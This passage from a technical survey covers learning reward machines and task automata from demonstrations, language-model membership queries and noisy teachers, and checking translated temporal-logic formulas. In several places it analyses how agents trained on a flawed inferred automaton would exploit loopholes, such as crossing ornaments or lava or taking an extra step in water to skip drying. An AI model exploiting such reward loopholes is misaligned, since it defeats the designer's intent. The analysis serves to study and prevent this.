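Repeated errors push Prob-IRM's belief in a machine state too high, as they do in RM-VLM. In an example by Parac and colleagues, an agent walks into a wall and stays on one square while the sensor keeps reporting coffee. Three readings raise the belief that the agent has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96. They found that this inflation had little practical effect in their experiments. But in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, the same way of updating beliefs performed poorly overall on the mining robot's task, where wrong guesses recur.

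The sensors may explain the difference. Most of the Prob-IRM experiments use simulated sensors with fixed error rates, which appear to err at random from step to step. One test instead used simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Such classifiers are more likely to repeat a mistake in the same place. The ones in this test were weakest at detecting ornaments, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.59. Agents with the handcrafted machine and agents with Prob-IRM both fell short of the best performance, and Prob-IRM was slightly worse.

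## Inferring the machine from demonstrations when no reward is seen

Prob-IRM can discount a doubtful detection because it has the outcome of each episode. Sometimes a designer has only recordings of somebody doing the task, without rewards or outcomes. A person might steer a robot through a few coffee deliveries, and the learner must then infer what counts as a delivery.

### Successes alone fit too many automata

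Suppose all three recordings read "coffee, office". A one-state automaton that accepts every trace fits them, and so does one that accepts only "coffee, office". The first would reward an agent whatever it did, while the second would reject a delivery that passed the mail room. Choosing the smallest automaton that fits doesn't help, because without a recorded failure it is always the one that accepts everything. This rule over-generalised even when rewards were available.

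In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a limit on learning from positive examples. In his model, a teacher presents examples of a language (here, the set of traces an automaton accepts) so that every member eventually appears, and the learner guesses the language after each example. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the right answer. No learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages of finite automata form such a class.

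For example, a patrol robot's task might be either "do at least one round and at most n", for some n, or "do any number of rounds". The teacher shows patrols of one round until the learner concludes that the maximum is one, then adds patrols of two rounds until it concludes that the maximum is two, and so on. A learner that can identify every limited task will keep changing its answer for ever, even though the demonstrations as a whole fit "any number of rounds".

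The theorem doesn't make any particular automaton unlearnable, and it doesn't cover learning from successes and failures together, which can identify every finite automaton in the limit. It also doesn't apply once the designer fixes the propositions and a maximum number of states, because that leaves only finitely many automata. The learner can then pick a candidate that accepts all the examples, as long as no other such candidate accepts only a proper subset of the same traces. Once the examples have ruled out every candidate that rejects some intended trace, the learner picks the intended automaton. But the examples have to cover enough of what the task permits. After three identical deliveries, for example, the chosen automaton is still far too strict. The learner also can't tell when it has found the intended automaton.

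### Scoring rules by how well they explain the demonstrations

Likelihood-based methods add an assumption about how demonstrators behave. Suppose, for illustration, that demonstrators pick uniformly among the traces a rule accepts. Each accepted trace then has a probability of 1/10 under a rule that accepts 10 traces and 1/100 under a rule that accepts 100. If three demonstrations fit both rules, their likelihood is one in a thousand under the narrower rule and one in a million under the broader one, a difference of a factor of 1,000. The accept-everything automaton gives the demonstrations the lowest likelihood of any rule that fits them.

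Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use a version of this idea that tolerates failed demonstrations. Let p be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and q the probability that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. The rule's score is

n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

or zero if p is below q. Accepting everything gives p = q = 1 and a score of 0. If all the demonstrations satisfy the rule, the score is n · ln(1/q), which rises as the rule becomes harder to satisfy by accident.

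The researchers prove that when one rule is contained in another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower rule scores at least as high. This lets their search skip many candidates. It also means that the score favours a rule that accepts only the demonstrated traces, so the only way to rule it out is to leave it out of the candidates.

The experiment used a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava", and five demonstrations had to convey a second rule: after stepping in water, dry off before recharging. The 930 candidates were short temporal formulas about the four kinds of tile, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search returned exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds, after computing q for 172 candidates. The task was made easier because the pool contained the intended rule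 and its grammar was too limited to spell out the five demonstrated routes step by step.

### Habits that look like rules

A learner can mistake a demonstrator's habits for requirements. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the north corridor of a building that has several, and only 10 of the 100 traces the intended rule accepts use that corridor. After three demonstrations, the rule "fetch coffee, take the north corridor, go to the office" makes the data 1,000 times as likely as the intended rule does. After ten demonstrations with the same habit, the factor is 10 billion, so more data of this kind makes the learner surer of the wrong rule. A prior that favours simple rules helps only if it penalises the extra condition by more than this factor.

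People often repeat a route because it is short or familiar. If the model of the demonstrator leaves out such preferences, it can explain the repetition only as chance or as part of the task.

When every demonstration has to satisfy the rule, one delivery through another corridor eliminates a corridor rule based on the demonstrator's habit. With the score that tolerates failures, eliminating it takes more varied demonstrations. In this invented example, the demonstrator makes five deliveries, and a random agent satisfies the intended rule 10 per cent of the time and the corridor rule 1 per cent.

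| Deliveries by another corridor | Score of the intended rule | Score of the corridor rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

If only one demonstration breaks the corridor rule, that rule still scores best, because the exception counts as a failed attempt. It takes two exceptions for the intended rule to score best. Demonstrations therefore need to vary in everything that doesn't matter to the task, which is hard to arrange when nobody has noticed the habit that should be varied.

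An agent trained on the corridor rule would still deliver coffee in this building, but it could never earn the reward in a building where the north corridor is closed.

### Demonstrators who can't foresee bad luck

The 2017 model assigns probabilities to whole traces, as though the demonstrator could choose the random outcomes of its actions as well as the actions themselves. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) removes this assumption. It models the demonstrator as following the most random policy that succeeds as often as the demonstrator does and bases each action only on what has already happened.

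Under this assumption, the demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to e^Q(a). The value Q(a) comes from working backwards from the end of the episode, where a trace has value θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. A higher θ means the demonstrator pursues the task more reliably. With θ = 3, for instance, a demonstrator choosing between a final action that is certain to succeed and one that is certain to fail would pick the first about 95 per cent of the time.

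The correction matters when a demonstration fails through bad luck. In one test, wind pushed the agent off course with probability 1/32 at each step, and the only demonstration was a failure. The causal model rated the true task more than three times as likely as each alternative. The older model ranked the true task last, below a trivial task that accepts any behavior.

In the main experiment, the researchers supplied six demonstrations without saying which had succeeded. The agent had to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and, if it got wet, dry off before recharging. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The table gives the natural logarithm of each rule's likelihood relative to that of a rule that accepts everything.

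| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Dry off before recharging | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and dry off | −2 |
| Recharge and dry off | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores 12 units higher than the runner-up, which omits the lava rule, a factor of about 160,000. The effect of each requirement depends on which others are already included. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score slightly, so a designer who tested the requirements one at a time would have thrown out the lava rule, but adding it to "recharge and dry off" raises the score by 12.

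These eight rules were the only candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia do not settle how to choose candidates and prior probabilities, but they consider good priors essential for avoiding overfitting.

### Guessing the missing failures

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) searches among DFAs directly instead of using a fixed list. It minimises the size of the automaton plus the "surprise" of the demonstrations, the negative logarithm of their likelihood under the causal model.

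DISS has no recorded failures to learn from, so it guesses some. It starts from a small automaton, predicts what an agent would do if that automaton described its task, and looks for a likely route that the demonstrator didn't take. It labels that route a failure and fits a new automaton to the labels. In the paper's example, the agent slips into the water and detours to a drying tile before heading for the charger. The detour would be surprising if the task were just "recharge and avoid lava". DISS therefore labels the direct route from water to charger a failure, and the next automaton has to reject it. The method can also guess missing successes, and it periodically returns to one of its best earlier sets of guesses in case a label was wrong.

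Given the lava and recharging rules, DISS needed only one unfinished demonstration and fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. Given two complete demonstrations and no rules, it learned both the drying rule and that lava ends the task in failure. These results are impressive for so little data, but both tests used the same small grid, and DISS can make the same mistake of treating a habit as a rule. If a demonstrator always takes the north corridor, every other corridor looks like a route to failure, and only the preference for small automata counts against adding the corridor to the rule.

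The learned automata also differed from the true one, mostly on sequences that the map and the 15-step planning limit made indistinguishable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, because no demonstration on a map without lava can show that the task forbids lava.

### What a perfectly observed policy reveals

Shehab and colleagues (2025) study what a learner could infer from complete data about the demonstrator's behaviour rather than a few demonstrations. The learner knows the environment's states and transition probabilities, the labelling function and an upper limit on the number of machine states, but sees neither rewards nor machine states. It receives the demonstrator's exact action probabilities in each environment state after every possible history of labels, up to a chosen length.

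They also assume that the demonstrator is optimal for a return that includes a bonus for acting randomly, so it takes every action with some probability. It therefore sometimes strays from the task, and the data include what it does next. These data are much more informative than Gold's positive examples, although the bad histories are not labeled.

If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two histories, the machine must be in different states after them. On the starting square in OfficeWorld, the demonstrator tends to go left before it has coffee and down afterwards, so "no coffee" and "has coffee" must be separate states. A satisfiability solver looks for the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories. Inverse reinforcement learning, which finds rewards that would make an observed policy optimal, fills in the rewards.

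But identical behaviour doesn't prove that two histories lead to the same state, so the learner can recover the machine only up to what Shehab and colleagues call policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities in every state after every possible history. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding potential-based shaping to a machine changes its rewards but not its optimal policy, so the learner couldn't detect the change from any number of demonstrations.

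The researchers prove that histories of length

|S| · u_max²

are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max the limit on machine states. As in LARL-RM's proof, the bound counts combined states, here those of the environment, the true machine and a candidate, because any longer history can be shortened by removing loops. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-cell grid with a four-state machine, the bound is 16 · 4² = 256 steps. The experiments needed far fewer.

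| Task | Length of histories | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 6 | the true one |
| The same patrol, with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | the true one |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 9 | the true one |
| Stack two arrangements and avoid a bad one, up to four states | 8 | over 1,000 |
| The same task, up to three states | 8 | one, smaller than the true one |

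The counts treat machines that differ only in how their states are numbered as one machine, except for the figure of over 1,000, which includes every machine the solver found. The hallway required longer histories because the demonstrator had to pass through it between rooms and so took more steps to reach each stage.

In the true machine, a robot that reaches the goal properly earns 1 at every later step, while one that passes through the bad arrangement gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. An observer can't distinguish the two final states from this behaviour, and the three-state machine has to merge them. That machine can still give a smaller reward on entering the bad arrangement, but its state afterwards doesn't record whether the robot went through it. A designer therefore couldn't use it to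 add a stage that only well-behaved robots may start.

### When the labels are hidden too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows the labelling function. The learner receives only the sequence of environment states and the demonstrator's action probabilities after each sequence, so the solver has to assign every environment state to a proposition while it builds the machine. The other assumptions and the bound of |S| · u_max² stay the same.

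On a 16-cell warehouse grid, the robot had to alternate between a pick-up cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. With histories of up to nine states, all 12 solutions had the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells, and differed only in the names they used. The learner also recovered the four-room patrol and its rooms. People supplied the name "danger zone"; the learner finds only that the four cells have the same effect on the task, and this grouping can't be used to identify the dangerous cells on another map.

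The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. For the patrol, histories of up to nine states produced about 414 million pairs that the machine had to separate, and storing them took 24.8 gigabytes. The 2026 method therefore starts with short histories, which leave many candidate machines, and then requests the extensions that would eliminate most of those candidates.

The method samples some of the remaining candidates and looks for two longer histories that end in the same cell. The best pair is one that half of the sampled candidates send to the same machine state and the other half send to different states. The method then queries how the demonstrator acts after each history. If the actions differ, every candidate that sends both histories to the same state is wrong. If the actions match, the pair rules out no candidates, because the demonstrator may act the same way in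 different states.

On the patrol task, histories of up to six states left 1,152 candidates, and the aim was to narrow these to the 36 renamings of the correct machine. Halving the candidates five times would be enough. With 200 sampled candidates and up to 250 queries at each length, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials reached the 36 by length 13, while choosing queries at random still left an average of 378 candidates. Choosing queries selectively reduced the memory for the stored pairs to 0.15 gigabytes and cut the running time from about two hours to one. On the warehouse task, all 15 trials succeeded by length 12 with 100 sampled candidates, while random queries had found nothing useful by length 20.

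A query here is a request for the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after a particular history. With a human demonstrator, the designer would have to recreate that history many times and count the person's choices. Suppose the person picks between two actions at random after each of two histories, and the designer records 20 choices after each. The number of times the person picks the first action will differ between the histories about seven times in eight, even though the behaviour is the same. If the learner treated every difference as real, it would add states that the task doesn't have. Shehab and colleagues say that robustness to limited data is still an open question for this version, and they describe it as a foundation rather than a finished practical method.

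### The same behaviour in one building, different rewards in another

Like JIRP's convergence guarantee, policy equivalence holds only for the environment that supplied the data. In a building without ornaments, the intended machine for the coffee task and a copy that ignores ornaments have the same optimal policy, and even unlimited histories can't distinguish them. If "ornament" is on the list of propositions, the solver can choose any destination state for that transition. A preference for the smallest machine favours leaving out the prohibition on ornaments, because the prohibition would need an extra failure state.

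Suppose both machines are used in a new building, where the shortest route takes 8 steps but crosses an ornament, and the detour takes 12. With γ = 0.9, the machine that ignores ornaments values the short route at 0.43 and the detour at 0.28, so its agent walks over the ornament. The other machine gives 0 for the short route, so its agent takes the detour. The demonstrations supported both machines equally, but the first has a loophole in the new building. To rule it out, the designer needs demonstrations from a building with ornaments, or must supply the rule about avoiding them another way, for instance in words.

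Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show a similar failure with an ordinary reward inferred from demonstrations by a standard method. The reward depends only on the current tile and whether the robot is wet. On the original grid, the best policy under this reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they removed one charging tile and kept the reward unchanged, the best route went through the lava. They argue that an explicit rule is safer because "avoid lava" keeps its meaning when the map changes. That is true if the learner has inferred the rule correctly, but the ornament example shows that a rule missing from the automaton gives no protection.

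The lava route was calculated to be optimal. None of these papers reports an agent exploiting an automaton inferred from demonstrations. Their experiments mostly compare the inferred rule or machine with the true one, and do not train new agents on the wrong candidates.

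## L*LM: combining demonstrations with a language model's answers

Written instructions can supply a rule that demonstrations don't show, such as the one about ornaments, and demonstrations may fill gaps in the instructions. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses both to infer an automaton from labelled traces. Some labels come from a language model that is given the instructions, and others come from an analysis of the demonstrations.

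### L\* and its two kinds of query

The method builds on L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L\*, a learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the intended automaton accepts a particular trace. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

For the coffee task without ornaments, the learner might start by asking whether the empty trace, "coffee" and "office" succeed. All three answers are no, so it proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "coffee, office", which should succeed. The learner then adds "office" to the end of each history it knows and asks about the results. The answer is no after the empty history or "office" but yes after "coffee", so "coffee" must lead to a new state. The completed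 delivery needs a third state because that trace is already a success. A few more queries determine the other transitions, and the second proposal is correct.

With a teacher that never errs, L\* always finds the smallest correct automaton. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) restates Angluin's result that the running time is polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. Equivalence queries are hard to answer in practice, because a designer who could compare a proposal with the intended automaton would already have that automaton. Many systems use a large number of random membership queries instead, according to *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*.

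### A language model in the teacher's place

L\*LM sends the language model only membership queries. The prompt contains the task description, the labels known so far and the model's earlier answers. The model writes out its reasoning and must finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers added "unsure" because the model often wrote that it didn't know and then gave a definite answer. They had also tried asking the model for a complete automaton, and the preprint version of *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results had seemingly random structure.

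L\*LM can run without L\*, using candidate elimination instead. This method uses a satisfiability solver to find two of the smallest automata that fit every label so far. The learner then asks the language model about a trace that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. A "yes" or "no" eliminates one of the two, and after "unsure" the learner tries another trace. L\* needs a "yes" or "no" to every query, so the researchers made it treat "unsure" as "no".

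L*LM learns from demonstrations using DISS, the method from the previous section that guesses labels to make a demonstrator's behaviour less surprising. In each round, DISS supplies its labels, the learner makes a fixed number of queries and proposes an automaton, and DISS scores the proposal and revises its labels. The algorithm keeps the automaton with the best score from any round. A cache stores all labels and answers, so L*LM never queries the language model about a trace that already has a label.

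### Seven queries about the charging robot

In the test task, a robot again has to reach a charger, avoid lava and dry off before recharging. A printed transcript begins with nine labels from the demonstrations, including success for "water, drying tile, charger" and failure for "water, charger". The learner then makes queries about seven traces.

| Trace | Answer | Rule the model checked |
|---|---|---|
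| lava, lava, water | no | reach a charger |
| charger, water | yes | reach a charger |
| lava, water | no | avoid lava |
| charger, charger, drying tile | yes | reach a charger |
| charger, water, water | yes | avoid lava |
| charger, charger | yes | reach a charger |
| charger, lava, drying tile, charger | no | avoid lava |

All seven answers are right if the drying rule applies only when the robot charges after getting wet. But the model checked only one rule each time. That is enough for a "no" if the rule is broken, but a "yes" requires all three rules to hold. A model that stopped as soon as it found a charger would also accept "charger, lava".

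The queries were also partly redundant. Under the prompt's rule that consecutive repeats count as one tile, only four of the seven traces were new. None of them tested whether the robot may charge while wet, and that information came from the demonstrations.

### What one wrong answer does

In a variant of the experiment, the language model wrote a program to answer the queries. One such program, by GPT-4o, merges repeated tiles and returns "yes" if the trace contains a charger and no lava. It would therefore accept "water, charger", even though its prompt listed that trace as a failure. The cache would override that answer, but the program would also accept "water, water, charger", which has no stored label.

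Suppose the learner queries the language model about this longer trace and treats the answer as correct. In the correct automaton, a step in water leads from "dry" to "wet", and further steps in water stay in "wet". To fit the new answer, the learner can make the second step in water return to "dry". The automaton then matches every label and has no more states than before, but one of its transitions is wrong.

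An agent rewarded by this automaton could take one more step in the water instead of drying off. Suppose a wet robot is 3 steps from a charger, the extra step in water adds 1 step, and the trip to a drying tile adds 4. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.66 for the loophole and 0.48 for the proper route. Nobody trained an agent on any of these automata, so this is deduced from the program.

The demonstrations might expose the mistake, but repeating the query can't, because the cache returns the stored answer. If the demonstrator could have taken a second step in the water but went to a drying tile instead, the detour is surprising under the wrong automaton, and DISS can label the shortcut a failure. The scoring also slightly penalizes the wrong automaton, because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues designed DISS's measure of size to ignore transitions that stay in the same state. If the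 demonstrator never had the option of a second step in water, only this small penalty counts against the wrong automaton, and the loophole could remain until someone uses the automaton on a map with a larger pond.

### Language alone, demonstrations alone and both

The researchers first tested the language models' answers without demonstrations, using seven simple languages of 0s and 1s that are a common benchmark. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo 30 membership queries for each language. Error rates ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, with a median of 33. The researchers credit the "unsure" option with lowering error rates by up to 10 per cent, but their tables show the same number of wrong answers with and without it.

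These rates probably exaggerate how often the models misjudge a clear rule, because at least two of the descriptions contain mistakes. One requires the numbers of 0s and 1s to differ by a multiple of 4, yet gives a sequence with one 0 and four 1s as a good example. Another requires an even number of each, yet lists "1, 0, 0, 1" as bad. On two other languages, both models got all 30 answers wrong, which is far worse than guessing and may mean that the answer key didn't match the description.

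The robot task experiments used two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model that newer ones have long surpassed. They varied the number of queries per round from 0 to 32, allowed or disallowed the answer "unsure", and either gave the model all three rules or replaced the drying rule with "unknown".

| Information used | Result |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone (0 queries) | No automaton scored as well as the true one within the allotted rounds |
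| Language alone (the first round) | Not enough to learn a good automaton, even with all three rules |
| Both | With all three rules, a good automaton after 5 to 15 rounds |

When demonstrations were combined with the language model's answers, the best score often matched the true automaton's. Many runs found exactly that automaton, and others found one almost indistinguishable from it on this map. The paper shows curves but doesn't report how many runs succeeded.

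The most persuasive result is that withholding the drying rule made little difference with candidate elimination, so the labels from the demonstrations evidently supplied the missing information. Withholding it did much more harm with L\*, which queries the model about many irrelevant traces and so gives it more chances to introduce an error. Allowing the model to answer "unsure" helped, especially with L\*. The programs the model wrote never led to an adequate automaton.

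The comparison overstates the benefit of combining the sources. Language alone had one round of at most 32 queries, whereas the combined method's 15 rounds allowed up to 480. Demonstrations alone were enough to recover the drying rule in the DISS experiments, so their failure here may depend on the particular demonstrations and the limit on rounds.

### Why asking again doesn't help

Asking a language model the same question several times and taking a vote removes random errors but not consistent ones. *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2024) proposes treating a language model as a teacher whose errors persist.

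The same researchers measured the problem in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026). They asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by 3, sampling 30 answers for each. For several numbers, the model was wrong more than half the time. If each answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote over 101 answers is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

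Their algorithm, CAPAL, compares many answers before it decides whether two histories belong in the same state. It adds the same continuations to both histories and counts how often the answers differ. If the model errs with probability η, independently on each trace, two histories from the same state will still receive different answers on a share

2η(1 − η)

of the continuations, or 18 per cent for η = 0.1. CAPAL separates the histories only when the share exceeds this figure by a margin for chance.

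That margin can cause CAPAL to miss a rare but important difference between two histories. With 100 continuations and a 5 per cent significance level, the threshold is about 32 per cent, unless the designer caps the margin. If the histories truly differ on only 10 of the 100 continuations, the expected share of different answers is about 24 per cent, so CAPAL will usually merge them. It could therefore lose a prohibition that matters in only a few situations. CAPAL then needs a counterexample to restore the prohibition, and the proof that the algorithm converges assumes a perfect source of counterexamples.

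Language models also have difficulties when they ask the queries instead of answering them. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (2026), language-model agents queried an exact teacher and were much less robust and efficient than classic learning algorithms.

### Counterexamples from the environment and from people

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applies CAPAL to instructions for a Minecraft agent, such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night". The system learns one automaton for the skill and another for the constraint, and GPT-5.5 answers the membership queries. The agent follows the shortest path to an accepting state in the combined automaton, without reinforcement learning.

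For skills, counterexamples come from running the automaton in the game, much as LARL-RM obtains them from observed rewards. If a skill automaton is too permissive, the agent takes the shortcut it allows, and the failed outcome exposes the error. When the researchers deliberately damaged correct skill automata, runs in the game revealed the damage 94 per cent of the time on average, but only 49 per cent for mining emerald ore.

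For constraints, one of the researchers supplied the counterexamples.

| Constraint | Counterexamples from a person | States in the final automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

Even when all the model's answers are correct, L\* can need up to one fewer counterexample than the automaton has states, so eight corrections for nine states would be unremarkable. Four corrections for two states are harder to explain without wrong answers or CAPAL's allowance for them, even though the rule is very simple.

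With the "sleep at night" constraint, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the rule in all five trials. Two agents that write ordinary code never did both, even with automatic checks on their behaviour. The paper excludes human counterexamples from its comparisons with such agents, but the constraint automaton it reports for this task has nine states, the same number as the one a person corrected. It is therefore unclear how much of the result GPT-5.5 could have achieved without human corrections.

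### When both sources miss the same rule

Two imperfect sources correct each other only if they make different mistakes. Suppose instructions omit a necessary rule in 30 per cent of tasks and demonstrations fail to show it in 20 per cent. If the omissions are independent, both sources miss the rule in 6 per cent of tasks. If the demonstrations fail only where the instructions do, the figure is 20 per cent, and the instructions have added nothing. (These rates are invented.)

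Independence is doubtful when one designer provides both sources. Someone who finds a rule too obvious to write down may also record the demonstrations in a place where the rule never matters. In the robot experiment, the demonstrations revealed the missing drying rule because the robot had slipped into the water. With a 1/32 chance of wind at each step, two demonstrations of ten steps each would contain no gust 53 per cent of the time. Without a gust, the recordings would not show the rule unless the demonstrator entered the water on purpose, and a model that hadn't read the rule could reasonably accept the sequence "water, charger".

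L\*LM also makes the demonstrations and the model's answers less independent by placing DISS's guesses in the model's prompt. Suppose DISS mistakes the north-corridor habit for a rule and labels a delivery through the south corridor a failure. The model would probably have accepted that delivery, but it is not asked because the cache already holds DISS's label, and that false label may influence the model's answers about similar routes. DISS may drop the label later, but the demonstrations can still override the model more easily than the model can override a guess based on the demonstrations.

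Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person who supplies counterexamples may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the model. A missing proposition can have a similar effect. If a task requires three cobblestones and no proposition represents their number, neither GPT-5.5 nor the automaton can distinguish one cobblestone from three. Running the automaton reveals the problem only if the test of success checks the number.

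A language model can sometimes use general knowledge about the world to supply a rule that both the instructions and the demonstrations omit. The L\*LM preprint gives the dangers of lava as an example, but warns that such knowledge may mislead the model when a task has unusual rules. For instance, a model that assumes every robot should avoid water would make the automaton too strict for a robot that has to clean a pond.

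## Checking a translated formula or a learned machine before using it

Suppose a designer writes "Fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on an ornament", and a language model returns

F(coffee ∧ F office).

The formula omits the ornament rule, G ¬ornament, so an agent trained on it will walk over an ornament whenever that shortens the delivery. Designers can check for such errors before training in several ways, and the methods give different results on this formula. Nobody appears to have published a test on this exact formula, so the results here are inferred from how each check works.

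A missing condition is a fair test because language models often leave conditions out. Missing parts were the largest group of faults in Newcomb and Ochoa's tally. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* (2026), Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write state machines for problems from an undergraduate course. The elements it included were nearly always at least partly right, but it left many out. Its first attempts scored only 55 per cent for the conditions on transitions. That score rose to 80 per cent when the researchers gave the model more worked examples and had it review its draft against a list of six common errors. A review of this kind might restore the ornament rule, but it still misses many conditions.

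### Grammar and contradictions

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines several automatic checks in a tool for open models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. The tool retrieves similar sentences with known translations, blocks ungrammatical symbols as the model writes, and returns parsing errors to the model. It then tests whether all the formulas can be true together.

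The faulty coffee formula is grammatical, so a parser accepts it. Making a model's output more grammatical doesn't necessarily make its meaning more accurate. When the researchers put the grammar in the prompt and blocked illegal symbols, more formulas parsed for all four models they tested, but fewer were correct. For Mistral-Nemo, the share that parsed rose from 51.4 to 85.7 per cent, while the correct share fell from 31.4 to 27.1 per cent. Adding the retrieved examples raised the correct share to 67.1 per cent.

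A satisfiability check determines whether any trace satisfies a formula. If none does, the solver returns a small set of conflicting requirements. Andresel and colleagues tried this on three deliberately contradictory requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver found the conflict. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request instead of G ¬granted. The solver again reported a conflict, now between "no request" and "some request", which pointed to the mistranslation.

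One version of the tool failed on another rewording, "requests are never granted". It translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or". A trace then has to satisfy only one of them, so the combined formula is no longer contradictory.

The faulty coffee formula passes the satisfiability check, as does any translation whose only fault is being too permissive. Any trace that satisfies the intended formula also satisfies a weaker one, so dropping a requirement cannot create a contradiction. The check is more useful for catching translations that are too restrictive. One mistranslation in the first section required the agent to be at the coffee machine and in the mail room at the same step. A solver would accept that formula by itself but report a contradiction once the designer added the fact that no square contains both.

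The solver also has to look for a finite trace, because training episodes end. The solver in LTLGuard looks for an infinite one. An infinite trace can satisfy the formula G X moving ("at every step, the robot moves at the next step"), but no finite trace can, because its last step has no next step.

### Parts of a rule that make no difference

A vacuity check finds parts of a formula that have no effect. A program replaces one part with "true" or "false" and tests whether the formula still accepts the same traces. In the coffee formula, replacing "coffee" with "true" leaves F office, which accepts a visit to the office without coffee. Replacing "office" with "true" leaves F coffee. Both replacements change which traces are accepted, so the formula passes, but the check can't detect a missing part.

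Vacuity checks are better suited to rules of the form "if a, then b", particularly when the designer can test the rules on an agent's recorded behaviour. The robot waiter from the section on translation had to move slowly whenever it held a glass, written G(glass → slow). Replacing "slow" with "false" gives G ¬glass, "the robot never holds a glass". If all the trained robot's traces satisfy this formula too, the robot has obeyed the rule only by never holding a glass.

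A simpler program could find the missing ornament rule by reporting every proposition on the designer's list that the formula never uses, provided the list includes "ornament". It would also report "mail", which the coffee task doesn't need, so somebody has to review the warnings. The check doesn't help if the model writes its own propositions, because a model that misses the ornaments won't create a proposition for them.

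### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation translates the formula back into English so that a person or another model can compare the result with the original request. *∀uto∃val* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) used a related procedure to test language models. A program generated a formula and had a model describe it in English. The same model, with no memory of the exchange, then turned the description back into a formula. A theorem prover or a comparison of automata determined whether the two formulas were equivalent. Because this procedure needs no human-written answers, the researchers could generate about 85,000 different test items.

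The tests covered propositional logic, first-order logic and regular expressions, but not LTL. Accuracy fell steeply as the expressions grew more complex, even for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, the strongest models in the study. In one example, a model was given ¬p11 ∧ ¬p8, which means that neither proposition is true, and described it as "It is not the case that both proposition p11 and proposition p8 are true". The formula translated back from that description allowed one of them to be true.

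One error with regular expressions would affect the coffee task. The expression 1\*0 means any number of 1s, possibly none, followed by a 0, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet often described 1\* as "one or more" 1s. If 1 stands for a visit to the coffee machine and 0 for a visit to the office, an automaton for 1\*0 rewards an agent that goes straight to the office. A designer who read the English description would think coffee was required and approve the automaton, even though it has the loophole they wanted to exclude.

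Conversely, Karia and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong description can lead back to a correct formula, so that two errors cancel. Their test began and ended with formulas, which a program can compare exactly. But a designer who translates English into a formula and back has to compare two English sentences, and no prover can establish that they mean the same thing.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use language models to check a translated formula against the original request. GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into natural language, and GPT-5.4 rates how well this description matches the request in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. One request was for two objects to overlap throughout a 10-unit period starting between times 12 and 17. The formula instead required the overlap between 20 and 30 units after the start. The back-translation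 repeated those numbers, GPT-5.4 detected the mismatch, and the system withheld the formula.

In another rejected example, the request made prop_2 conditional on prop_1 and added that "this scenario has to always hold" from 3 to 12 time units. The model applied the whole condition between times 3 and 12. The reference formula applies it at all times and requires prop_2 from 3 to 12 units after each occurrence of prop_1. The English could reasonably mean either. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so some recorded errors are probably differences of interpretation.

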